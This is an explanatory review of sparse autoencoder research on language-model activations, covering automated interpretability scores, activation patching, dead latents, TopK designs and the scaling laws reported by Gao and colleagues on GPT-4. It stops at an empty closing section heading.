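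Huben et al. studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They worked mainly on the residual stream, which has 512 numbers per token in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger one. Their autoencoders had tied weights and no decoder bias. They trained each one on 5 to 50 million activations, using text from the Pile, a large public collection. They reported that this took orders of magnitude less compute than training the subject models.

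### How a language model scores a latent

Even these small autoencoders have hundreds or thousands of latents per layer, too many to read through by hand. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used an automated interpretability score that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had introduced for single neurons. One language model writes an explanation of the latent, and another tries to predict the latent's activity from that explanation:

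1. The researchers take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They record the latent's strength on every token and rescale the strengths to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. They pick the 20 fragments with the strongest activations and show five of them to GPT-4, with the strength on each token. GPT-4 writes a short explanation of when the latent is active.
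3. GPT-3.5 receives the explanation and ten new fragments without their strengths. Five contain strong activations, and five are random fragments in which the latent's strength varies. GPT-3.5 predicts the strength on every token.
4. The correlation between the predicted and the real strengths is the score. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction unrelated to the real strengths scores about 0.

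Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 for the prediction step too. Cunningham and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5 because the step requires token probabilities, which OpenAI's public interface did not provide for GPT-4.

Suppose GPT-4 explains a latent as "apostrophes", but the latent is active only on apostrophes before an "s". A passage of eight tokens contains two apostrophes, one before an "s" and one in "don't". GPT-3.5 predicts an activation of 10 for both apostrophes and 0 for the other tokens, but the actual activation is 10 for the apostrophe before the "s" and 0 everywhere else. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is about 0.65. It would be the same if GPT-3.5 had predicted 5 instead of 10, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

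Huben et al. list the scores of the first five latents in layer 1 of the residual stream. The order of latents is arbitrary, so they did not pick these five for their scores.

| GPT-4's explanation, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | -0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5 and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
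| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

A high score means that a short text predicts the latent's activity, even if the text names several unrelated concepts. For example, the latent with the highest score is not the most monosemantic. Its explanation combines a number with personal names, and GPT-3.5 could predict its activity fairly well because GPT-4 had described that mixture.

### The comparison with other directions

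To compare sparse autoencoders with other methods, Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 latents per layer from autoencoders with twice as many latents as dimensions. They also scored 150 directions from each of four alternatives: the coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for directions along which the data vary independently.

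In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than all four alternatives, but their advantage shrank in deeper layers. By layer 4, ICA scored about as well, and in the final layer the latents were barely ahead. The coordinates of the residual stream scored no better than random directions, as one would expect if this space has no privileged basis.

Sparse autoencoders may work less well in later layers. Or the scoring method may be at fault, since a late latent is often best explained by its effect on the next token, and GPT-4 was given only the text on which the latent was active. Huben et al. mention both possibilities but cannot distinguish between them using their scores.

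Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the comparison might have been unfair because latents are active less often than PCA directions. The latents' biases were always negative in practice, so each latent responds to less than half of the activation space, while a PCA direction is active on a full half. They therefore ran versions of PCA and ICA that kept only a fixed number of directions active on each token, about as many as in a comparable autoencoder. This change removed at most a small fraction of the latents' advantage.

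The other concern was the choice of text. Half of the scored fragments contain unusually strong activations, which are easy to tell apart from the weak ones in random text. When only random fragments were used, scores fell considerably for every method, though the latents still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers. Random text is in principle the fairer test because it covers a latent's whole range of activity. But each score uses only 640 tokens, and a random sample of that size will contain no strong activations for most latents. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect random-only scores to be too low.

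Autoencoders with fewer latents than dimensions had similarly high interpretability scores, so high scores alone are not evidence for superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The larger autoencoders reconstructed activations better, so they explained more of the activity at about the same level of interpretability.

### How far to trust the score

According to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the vast majority of explanations for GPT-2's 307,200 neurons score poorly, but more than 1,000 neurons have explanations that score at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 neurons from this top group. They generated sentences that fit each explanation and searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron. The neurons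 were active on only 64% of the strings that fit their explanations, and only 50% of the strings that activated them fit the explanations. Within this group, higher-scoring explanations were not more accurate.

One of their examples shows how such errors can go undetected. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about "2001", but this can lower the score only if "2001" appears in the fragments used for scoring. If one random fragment in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five does is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the explanation can get a perfect score.

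Huang and colleagues tested neurons, which may be harder to describe than latents. But the weakness in the sampling applies to both, since Cunningham and colleagues also scored explanations on five strong and five random fragments. Their ranking of methods is more reliable than the individual scores because every method went through the same procedure, though that procedure may raise some methods' scores more than others'. Bricken and colleagues point out that mixing top examples with random text mostly tests whether the explanation of a sparse latent can distinguish strong activations from zero. The versions of PCA and ICA with a fixed number of active directions partly address this objection, since they are about as sparse as the autoencoder.

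The score is also limited to the text that activates a latent. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. To find out what a direction does, researchers have to change it and see how the output changes.

### Activation patching

The standard way of doing this is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Researchers choose two similar prompts, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They run the subject model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. Then they run it on the Colosseum prompt, but replace some of its activations with copies of the saved ones. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activations carry information about which landmark the prompt names.

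Removing activations, called ablation, is less specific than patching. It disturbs anything the activations contribute to, including the model's handling of English or of statements about places. Patching does not disturb these because both prompts share them. For the same reason, a patching result concerns only the difference between the two prompts and may not hold for other kinds of text. Patching one component at a time also misses effects that occur only when two components change together.

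Cunningham and colleagues applied patching to latents in a task called indirect object identification. The model has to complete sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is "Bob". For each such base sentence, they wrote a target sentence with a different indirect object, for example "Vanessa". They ran Pythia-410M on the target sentence and saved the strength of every latent at one layer. Then they ran it on the base sentence and replaced the activation $x_i$ at each token *i* with

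$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_{i,j} - c_{i,j})\, w_j$$

Here $F$ is the set of latents to patch, $c_{i,j}$ is the strength of latent *j* on the base sentence, $\bar{c}_{i,j}$ is its strength on the target sentence, and $w_j$ is its direction. For example, a latent for "Bob" might have strength 3 on the base sentence and 0 on the target, and a latent for "Vanessa" might have strength 0 on the base and 2 on the target. Patching both subtracts three times the "Bob" direction and adds twice the "Vanessa" direction. The rest of the activation does not change, including whatever the autoencoder did not reconstruct.

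The researchers measured success by the KL divergence between the patched model's predictions and the original model's predictions on the target sentence. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and is zero when they are identical. To choose $F$, they used an algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which automates the search for the parts of a model that matter to a task. They treated each latent's effect on the KL divergence, averaged over 50 examples, as independent of the others. The algorithm ordered the latents so that patching the next one usually brought the predictions closer to the target. $F$ was the first few latents in this order. The researchers ordered the PCA directions in the same way.

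At layer 11, patching the latents took fewer directions and smaller changes to the activation to reach a given KL divergence than patching PCA directions did. This was not true of an autoencoder trained without the L1 penalty, so the advantage seems to come from sparsity rather than from training an autoencoder.

The sparser autoencoders had a drawback, though. Even with every latent patched, the predictions stayed some distance from the target. The formula explains why. If $e$ is the part of the base activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct and $\bar{e}$ is the same for the target activation $\bar{x}$, then patching every latent gives

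$$x' = \bar{x} + e - \bar{e}$$

The two reconstruction errors generally differ, so the patched activation doesn't exactly match the target activation. A full set of PCA directions reconstructs both activations exactly, so patching all of them leaves no gap. A larger L1 penalty increases the autoencoder's errors and widens the gap.

PCA is a fair comparison because it also needs no labels, but it isn't a demanding one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, set a higher standard on the same task, using GPT-2 Small. They labelled each sentence with its two names and their order. For each label, they averaged the activations of all sentences that had it and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. To change a label, they removed its direction and added the new label's direction. For edits where the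 results were informative, the model's prediction matched the one from patching in the real activations more than 80% of the time.

Makelov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on general web text and found interpretable latents for the task. But they often had to change 32 or more latents to get a statistically significant effect, and some edits replaced almost the entire reconstruction. These autoencoders gave about as much control as others trained on the task's own sentences with the directions frozen at random values. Makelov and colleagues had not tuned their autoencoders thoroughly, and they worked on individual attention heads instead of the residual stream, so their result is not a direct failure to replicate Huben et al. It does suggest that sparse autoencoders can beat PCA and still have a lot of room for improvement.

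### Apostrophes and closing parentheses

Huben et al. also examined a few latents closely. One is active mostly on apostrophes, and more weakly on similar tokens such as other punctuation marks. When they reduced the model's activation along this latent's direction just enough to make the latent inactive, the token "s" had the largest drop in logit (the model's raw score for a possible next token). This is consistent with the latent detecting apostrophes and helping the model predict the "s" in possessives and in words like "let's".

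Other latents respond to apostrophes in contexts like "I'll" or "don't". By contrast, the residual stream coordinate that best represents apostrophes also represents other things, depending on its level of activity. These are selected examples. The researchers found the latent by checking which latents were most active on an apostrophe in a test sentence, and it ranked third. The top latent mainly read from a single outlier coordinate of the residual stream, and the second responded to apostrophes after "O", as in "O'Brien".

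Huben et al. traced the causes of one latent back through earlier layers. This latent, in the last layer of Pythia-70M, is active inside parentheses, and its direction most increases the logits of tokens that contain a closing parenthesis. They took 20 contexts in which the latent reached at least half its maximum strength, removed each latent in the previous layer in turn, and measured how much the parenthesis latent weakened. They then repeated this for the most influential latents, layer by layer, to build a tree of causes. Many latents in the tree correspond to similar things in successive layers, and they often have similar directions.

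The parenthesis latent is in the layer where latents had almost no advantage over the alternatives in the automated scores. Its clear role gives some support to the idea that the scores undervalue latents in late layers, but it is only one example. The researchers had also tried to find connections between layers from the weights alone, by passing a latent's direction through an MLP and comparing the output with the next layer's latents, but they found no meaningful connections.

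### What the autoencoders left out

When Huben et al. replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so the loss rose by about 0.47 (ln 40 - ln 25). A perplexity of 25 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. The increase is large for a change to one layer of an already weak model. It shows that the reconstruction loses much of the information the model uses, which limits how much the interpretable latents can explain about the model as a whole.

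The researchers also compared autoencoders with different L1 penalties. Reconstruction worsened steadily as sparsity increased, with no sharp bend in the curve. A bend might have marked the natural number of active features. Its absence is some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, though the researchers say confirming this would take many more experiments.

On MLP activations, the method found many latents that were easier to interpret than the neurons, but many others were dead. In an autoencoder with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, which leaves fewer usable latents than neurons. The early layers were an exception. Large numbers of latents died even without an L1 penalty, so the penalty cannot be the only cause. Huben et al. attribute the problem to the MLP's nonlinear function, which leaves much of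 the activation space unused, so a latent can easily get stuck pointing into an empty region.

### The one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues

Bricken and colleagues had much more success with MLP activations, in a much simpler model with one layer, 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 numbers. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues used. Most of their analysis concerns an autoencoder with 4,096 latents. They excluded 168 of these latents that were never active in 100 million examples and another 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million.

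They trusted human judgement more than any automatic measure. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. A neuron with several meanings can look monosemantic if a rater sees only its strongest examples, so Jermyn saw examples from each one's whole range of activity and rated parts of that range separately, 412 in all. The ratings covered confidence in the interpretation, its specificity, and how well it fit both the active tokens and the effects on the model's predictions.

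The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis. The difference is large, but the scores came from one rater, who was on the research team. The interpretations also fit strong activations better than weak ones. One explanation Bricken and colleagues consider is that some latents point slightly away from the correct direction.

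For some latents, the researchers could check the interpretation without a rater. Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent is active, ranging from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. When the researchers held the latent at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, the generated text fit the interpretation. They also trained another transformer from a different random start and found a latent in it whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the original Arabic latent.

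Wider autoencoders tended to split a concept across more latents. The autoencoder with 512 latents had one specific to base64, a way of encoding data as text. With 4,096 latents there were three, including one that was active on single digits within base64 strings, and with 16,384 there were many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They conjecture that related features have similar directions, and that a small autoencoder represents a cluster of them with one broader latent.

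Bricken and colleagues also used automated scores, with Anthropic's model Claude writing the explanations and predicting the activations. Latents again did much better than neurons. Claude also judged from the explanation whether a latent or neuron would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The autoencoder's training uses no information about these effects on the output, so this second test is an independent check on the interpretation.

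Bricken and colleagues found a problem with the activation score in a control experiment. They shuffled the entries in each of the one-layer transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. Its latents had a higher median score than those from the real model, but many of them responded to only a single token, which is trivial to explain. Among latents that responded to more than one token, those from the real model scored higher. The real model also did better in the human ratings and in the test of effects on the output. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, later found similar scores for trained and random versions of much larger models in many settings.

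Bricken and colleagues found that replacing the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction increased prediction loss by only 21% as much as setting them to zero. By this measure, the autoencoder recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution. An autoencoder with 131,072 latents and the same penalty recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues consider such percentages too generous, because a model without its MLP may be an especially poor baseline. The percentages also aren't comparable with the rise in perplexity from 25 to 40, because Cunningham and colleagues replaced the whole residual stream at one layer, whereas in the one-layer model much of the information bypasses the MLP and reaches the output unchanged.

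A single layer also makes it easy to work out what a latent does, because its effect on the logits is nearly linear. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that this makes linear features more likely to appear and the findings less likely to carry over to deeper models. They were reassured that Cunningham and colleagues had found interpretable latents in models with several layers. That evidence covered models only up to Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, and Bricken and colleagues called scaling the method to frontier models one of the most important open questions.

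## What did Gao et al. (2024) find when they scaled the method up?

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described an autoencoder with 16 million latents that they had trained on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. They also trained many smaller autoencoders to measure how reconstruction error depends on compute, width and sparsity, and to test whether wider autoencoders learn better latents.

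Gao et al. studied GPT-2 small, an open model with 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers, and a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training set-up but differ in size, ending with GPT-4 itself. Many of the detailed tests cover only GPT-2 small. The team fed in text in passages of 64 tokens. They used batches of 131,072 activations, 32 times the 4,096 common at the time, so that many processors could work in parallel.

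Gao et al. report a normalised error, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation. A value of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than guessing the average.

### TopK against ReLU, gated and ProLU

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU plus an L1 penalty, the gated design, and ProLU. Like JumpReLU, ProLU sets every pre-activation below a learned threshold to zero, but it estimates the threshold's gradient differently.

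With 32,768 latents and the same L0, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU and ProLU, and about the same error as the gated design. The gap between TopK and ReLU grew with width. TopK's advantage was larger on downstream loss, the subject model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. On GPT-2 small with 131,072 latents, it beat all the alternatives on this measure, including the gated design. Even at the same reconstruction error, TopK had a lower downstream loss. TopK also did better in the GPT-4 runs, though the team was less confident in those results.

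The comparison seems reasonably fair, because the team tried several learning rates and penalty strengths for each alternative, and the alternatives had no more dead latents than TopK. Shrinkage explains only part of ReLU's disadvantage, since correcting the strengths of the active latents narrowed the gap between ReLU and TopK but did not close it. The rest must come from the latents' directions or from which latents are active.

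A month later, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared TopK with gated and JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B, at three sites in each of three layers. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU's downstream loss was as low as TopK's or lower. Five people rated 405 latents, and no design was clearly easier to interpret. Bussmann and colleagues then found that BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but on Gemma 2 2B JumpReLU harmed the model's predictions less except at the sparsest setting. The differences among these newer designs are small, and none of the comparisons shows that one of them learns more interpretable latents.

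### Keeping latents alive

In tests on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of the latents were dead when they did nothing to prevent it. Two changes account for most of the reduction they achieved.

One technique is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent begins by detecting the direction it adds to the reconstruction. This initialization also substantially lowered the final reconstruction error.

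The other is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which resembles an earlier technique of Anthropic's. It trains dead latents on whatever the active latents fail to reconstruct:

1. The training program flags the latents that count as dead.
2. For each activation $x$, the program computes the remaining error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. It picks the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, usually 512 of them, and decodes them on their own into a vector $\hat{e}$.
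4. It adds a small multiple of their squared error to the loss, usually 1/32:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert^2$$

Suppose the activation is (2, 0.5) and the only active latent has direction (1, 0), so the reconstruction is (2, 0) and the remaining error is (0, 0.5). The ordinary loss doesn't update dead latents on this token, but the auxiliary loss moves the chosen ones towards (0, 1), the direction of the error. Once a dead latent represents that direction well, it can rank among the *k* largest and contribute to the reconstruction.

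AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation, because it reuses the encoder's pre-activations, which take the most computation to produce. With both changes, 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead, leaving about 15 million working latents. That is more than in Templeton and colleagues' much wider autoencoder.

Later work supports the auxiliary loss (AuxK) but also shows where it fails. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that without AuxK, between 61% and 83% of latents were dead at three layers of the open model Qwen3-8B. With it, almost none were dead, even in autoencoders four times as wide. But AuxK helps only latents whose pre-activations are positive but never among the *k* largest. A latent with a negative pre-activation gets no gradient from it, according to *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).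 In experiments with moderate outliers in the activations, AuxK kept latents from entering this state. With extreme outliers, most latents in this state had been in it since initialisation, and AuxK could do little for them.

### Error against compute

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the resources a run uses. Researchers had long fitted such laws to the pretraining of language models. Gao and colleagues asked first how low the error can go for a given amount of training compute, at whatever width and number of tokens work best. For GPT-4, they found

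$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the compute for training the autoencoder, as a fraction of the compute for pretraining GPT-4. The formula gives an error of about 0.31 at a ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute and 0.24 at a hundred-thousandth. A hundred times more compute therefore removes about a third of the error above 0.09. The smallest autoencoders did not fit the trend.

The team nevertheless calls this way of choosing a width "arguably unprincipled". People train a language model for its predictions, so they want a lower loss, but they train an autoencoder mainly for its latents rather than its reconstructions. A wider autoencoder can also reach a lower error more easily because it has more latents to choose its *k* from, so a lower error at greater width doesn't by itself mean that the latents are better.

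### Error at convergence

Gao and colleagues therefore also trained autoencoders until the error had nearly stopped falling. The number of tokens this took grew with the number of latents $n$, roughly as $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. On GPT-4, training ten times as many latents takes about 4.5 times as many tokens. Since only *k* latents are active on each token, the average latent then learns from less than half as many tokens as before. If the trend continued, the average latent in a wide enough autoencoder would have almost no examples to learn from, so the trend must break at some point.

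The largest learning rate that still converged was proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so an autoencoder with four times as many latents needs half the learning rate. The best learning rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best one for a fixed compute budget. In practice, Gao et al. would stop training somewhere between these two regimes.

For GPT-4 autoencoders trained to convergence, one formula covers both width and sparsity:

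$$L(n,k) = e^{\,\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \,\ln n} + e^{\,\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

The fitted constants are α = -0.50, β<sub>k</sub> = 0.26, β<sub>n</sub> = -0.017, γ = -0.042, ζ = -1.32 and η = -0.085. For a fixed *k*, the formula simplifies to a power of *n* plus a constant. With *k* = 32, ln *k* is 3.47. The exponent of *n* is then -0.017 - 0.042 × 3.47, or about -0.163, and the factor in front of it is $e^{-0.50 + 0.26 × 3.47}$, or about 1.49. The constant is $e^{-1.32 - 0.085 × 3.47}$, or about 0.20:

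$$L(n, 32) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

At 100,000 latents, the error is 0.23 + 0.20 = 0.43. At a million, it is 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.36. The same calculation for *k* = 128 shows how the number of active latents matters:

| Active latents (*k*) | Exponent of *n* | Error at 100,000 latents | Error at 1 million latents | Constant term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | -0.163 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 128 | -0.221 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

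Because γ is negative, extra width helps more when more latents are active. η is also negative, so the constant term shrinks as *k* grows, but only slowly. The team's plotted runs for this law have fewer than a million latents, so the figures for a million are extrapolations from the fit. For a billion latents with *k* = 32, the fit still predicts an error of 0.25.

The law holds only while *k* is much smaller than *d*. As *k* approaches *d*, reconstruction becomes trivial, because *d* independent directions can reproduce any activation. An autoencoder can then reconstruct activations well by learning the directions of greatest variance and keeping them active nearly all the time, as in principal component analysis. On GPT-2 small, where *d* is 768, the first signs of these nearly always active latents appeared at *k* = 256, and there were many at 512. Extra width also reduced the error much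 less at 512 than at smaller *k*.

With *k* fixed at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 series needed wider autoencoders to reach the same error, and error fell more slowly as width increased. An autoencoder wide enough for one model will therefore probably be too narrow for a larger successor. The series covers about six orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, so this is a broad trend.

### Why part of the error remains

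Formulas without the constant term fitted the data substantially worse. This surprised Gao and colleagues because an autoencoder of unlimited width could reconstruct everything, even with *k* = 1, by having a latent for every possible direction.

Gao et al. tentatively explain the constant by suggesting that activations mix components with different amounts of structure. As an extreme case, they trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional random noise, which has no structure to learn. The error fell with width $n$ roughly as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with $n^{-0.26}$ for real activations from GPT-2 small. Doubling the width therefore removes about 16% of the error on real activations but only 3% of the error on noise. If activations contain something like noise, its share of the error would fall so slowly that it would look constant at any practical width, even though it isn't a true limit.

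Another possible cause is curvature. Gao and colleagues fitted their joint law at a single layer of GPT-4. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted similar laws to 844 of the Gemma Scope autoencoders, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The benefit of extra width was large near the input, fell to a low point in the middle layers and peaked about five sixths of the way through the model. Gao and colleagues used a layer at that depth in GPT-4, and the Gemma exponent there was within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value. The GPT-4 law may therefore overstate the benefit of extra width in middle layers, where Templeton and colleagues and others have often placed their autoencoders.

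Zaher and colleagues attribute the variation to the shape of the data. If activations lie on a curved surface, a sum of a few fixed directions can only approximate it, much as short straight lines approximate a circle. At layers left out of the fit, measures of curvature predicted the exponent better than depth did. In a controlled experiment with 150 artificial surfaces, a surface's number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as the autoencoder got wider, and its curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width. Autoencoders reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly.

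The evidence from real models is weaker because the Gemma Scope autoencoders of different widths had different training budgets, and only six layers had autoencoders of enough different widths to estimate a constant term.

Curved surfaces also make it less clear what a falling error means. In the simplest picture, every feature is either present or absent, and an autoencoder with *n* latents learns the *n* most common features, so every extra latent represents a new one. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show that in this picture the reducible error follows a power law if the feature frequencies do. If the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+r)}$, the reducible error falls as $n^{-r}$.

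But a power law can also arise when the autoencoder learns few new features. Suppose one common feature is a circle, such as the days of the week arranged in order. An autoencoder can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with more and more latents, each covering a shorter arc. If this lowers the loss more than learning a rare feature would, most of the latents end up representing the common feature. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an autoencoder with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

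They do not know whether real autoencoders behave this way. The best reason for doubt comes from their own experiments, where they let the points on a surface vary in strength as well as position, as real features seem to. Extra latents then stopped helping after about two per dimension, so hardly any were wasted. Still, the error curve alone is not enough to tell whether an autoencoder has found many features or covered a few very finely.

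### How much of GPT-4 survives the substitution

Gao and colleagues proposed four measures of quality besides low reconstruction error, which they did not treat as the goal. Downstream loss, the closest of the four to reconstruction, shows whether the autoencoder keeps the part of the activation that the subject model needs.

For autoencoders with the same sparsity at the same layer, the reconstruction error predicted the increase in downstream loss well, through another power law. Across the layers of GPT-2 small, the two had no clear relation. In the last two layers, the reconstruction error fell while the damage to the model's predictions kept growing. Another exception is the first token of a passage, whose activation is more than ten times as long as those of other tokens at most layers. Its normalised error is low, but replacing its activation with the reconstruction does unusual damage,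 probably because attention at later tokens relies on it.

The autoencoder with 16 million latents recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's performance, measured against the baseline that Bricken and colleagues used, zeroed activations. That baseline is especially weak here because zeroing the residual stream severely damages the model's performance. Suppose a hypothetical model has a loss of 2, and zeroing raises it to 12. A reconstruction that recovers 98.2% of the difference still raises the loss by 0.18, which is a large increase for a language model.

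Gao et al. (2024) replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction and asked how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. The answer was about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The 10% figure measures how much performance survives the substitution, not how much compute it took to train the autoencoder. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of the work, describes the performance as equivalent to that of a model trained with roughly ten times less compute. By this measure the loss is severe. The autoencoder may leave out the part of the activations that distinguishes GPT-4 from a model with a tenth of its compute, and the latents cannot explain that part.

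### Do the latents include features people expect?

The probe measure is based on features that a good autoencoder should plausibly find. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no tasks. Some involve deciding whether a review is positive, whether a text is in Spanish or whether it is base64 data. Others involve deciding whether a named person is a journalist or an athlete, or whether a phrase such as "blood pressure" is present.

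For each task, they trained a very small classifier, called a probe, on every latent separately. With $z_i$ the pre-activation of latent *i* and $y$ the correct answer (1 or 0), they looked for the lowest loss that any single latent allows:

$$\min_{i,w,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-y\ln\sigma(wz_i+b)-(1-y)\ln(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\big]$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The probe has only a weight $w$ and an offset $b$, so it can do well only if one latent already separates the two answers. On a task with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perfect latent gives 0. Single coordinates of GPT-4's residual stream had an average loss of 0.600 across the tasks, not far below the loss from guessing.

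Latents scored better than these coordinates. Wider autoencoders generally scored better than narrower ones, and TopK generally scored better than ReLU. Scores on GPT-4 also improved during training, although the autoencoder was not trained on the tasks' labels. In the autoencoder with 16 million latents, the relevant latents began to emerge after about 10 billion tokens. As *k* increased, scores on GPT-2 small improved and then worsened.

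The measure takes little compute, but it depends on strong assumptions about which features a model ought to have. Gao et al. also found it quite noisy. A wider autoencoder also offers more candidates for the best latent, so some improvement with width would be unsurprising even if the typical latent were no better.

### Can simple explanations predict the latents?

Explanations that are too broad can do well on the automated score of Bills and colleagues, as with the neuron for "2000". Gao and colleagues also mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation that covers every "stop" scores highly. Such an explanation has high recall but low precision, because it covers the cases in which the feature is active but also many in which it is not. The problem is worse in wider autoencoders because their latents tend to be more specific.

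Measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator was too expensive, so Gao et al. used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), a much cheaper method that explains a latent as a set of short token patterns, some with wildcards. N2G takes up to 16 random passages on which the latent is active and finds the shortest ending of each that still activates the latent at half strength or more. It then replaces the tokens in this ending with padding, one at a time, and makes a token a wildcard if the latent stays active without it. In the example, "stop" alone would not activate the latent, so the pattern would have to include "don't" or "can't".

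On GPT-2 small, latents were easiest to explain this way when the autoencoder had many latents and few were active. Explanations of TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall and more than 0.9 times the precision of explanations of ReLU latents. The team takes this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer stray activations.

Gao et al. also tested how much of the model N2G explanations cover. They predicted every latent's strength from its token patterns, decoded the predictions and put the result back into GPT-2 small. In the best case, the model did better than one that predicts each token from the previous token alone, which is a weak baseline. Most of what the autoencoder reconstructs remained unexplained, but this may be due to the explanations rather than the latents, because N2G can express only simple patterns.

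Gao et al. also applied Bills and colleagues' score to 400 random latents from each autoencoder. The scores partly distinguished autoencoders with many dense latents from the others, but otherwise showed no clear trend with width or sparsity. So the evidence that wider autoencoders have more explainable latents comes mostly from a method that can capture only token patterns.

### Do the latents have narrow effects?

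The last measure concerns what latents do to the output. If a model's computation is sparse, removing one natural feature should change the predictions for only a few tokens. Gao and colleagues removed latents one at a time at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and recorded the change in every logit over 16 token positions. At each position, they subtracted the median change, since raising all logits equally has no effect on the probabilities. They then measured how concentrated the changes were:

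$$\frac{1}{VT}\left(\frac{\sum_i |\Delta_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}}\right)^2$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $T$ is the number of positions and the $\Delta_i$ are the changes in the logits. With only four logits, changes of 3, 0, 0 and 0 give (3/3)² / 4 = 25%, because one logit in four is affected. Changes of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give (4/2)² / 4 = 100%.

The latents scored between 10% and 14%. Coordinates of the residual stream scored 60%, close to the 64% expected of random changes. The latents' effects are therefore much narrower than the coordinates', but still broad in absolute terms. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and the test covered 800,000 logits, so a score of 10% is equivalent to about 80,000 logits.

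Wider autoencoders generally did better on this measure and the others, but the best number of active latents, *k*, depended on the measure. Raising *k* narrowed the effects and improved the probe scores, but made the latents harder to explain by token patterns. Both gains reversed at *k* = 512, where many latents are dense. In GPT-2 small, later layers similarly had narrower effects and better probe scores than early layers, but were harder to explain by token patterns.

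### What the latents looked like, and what the runs left open

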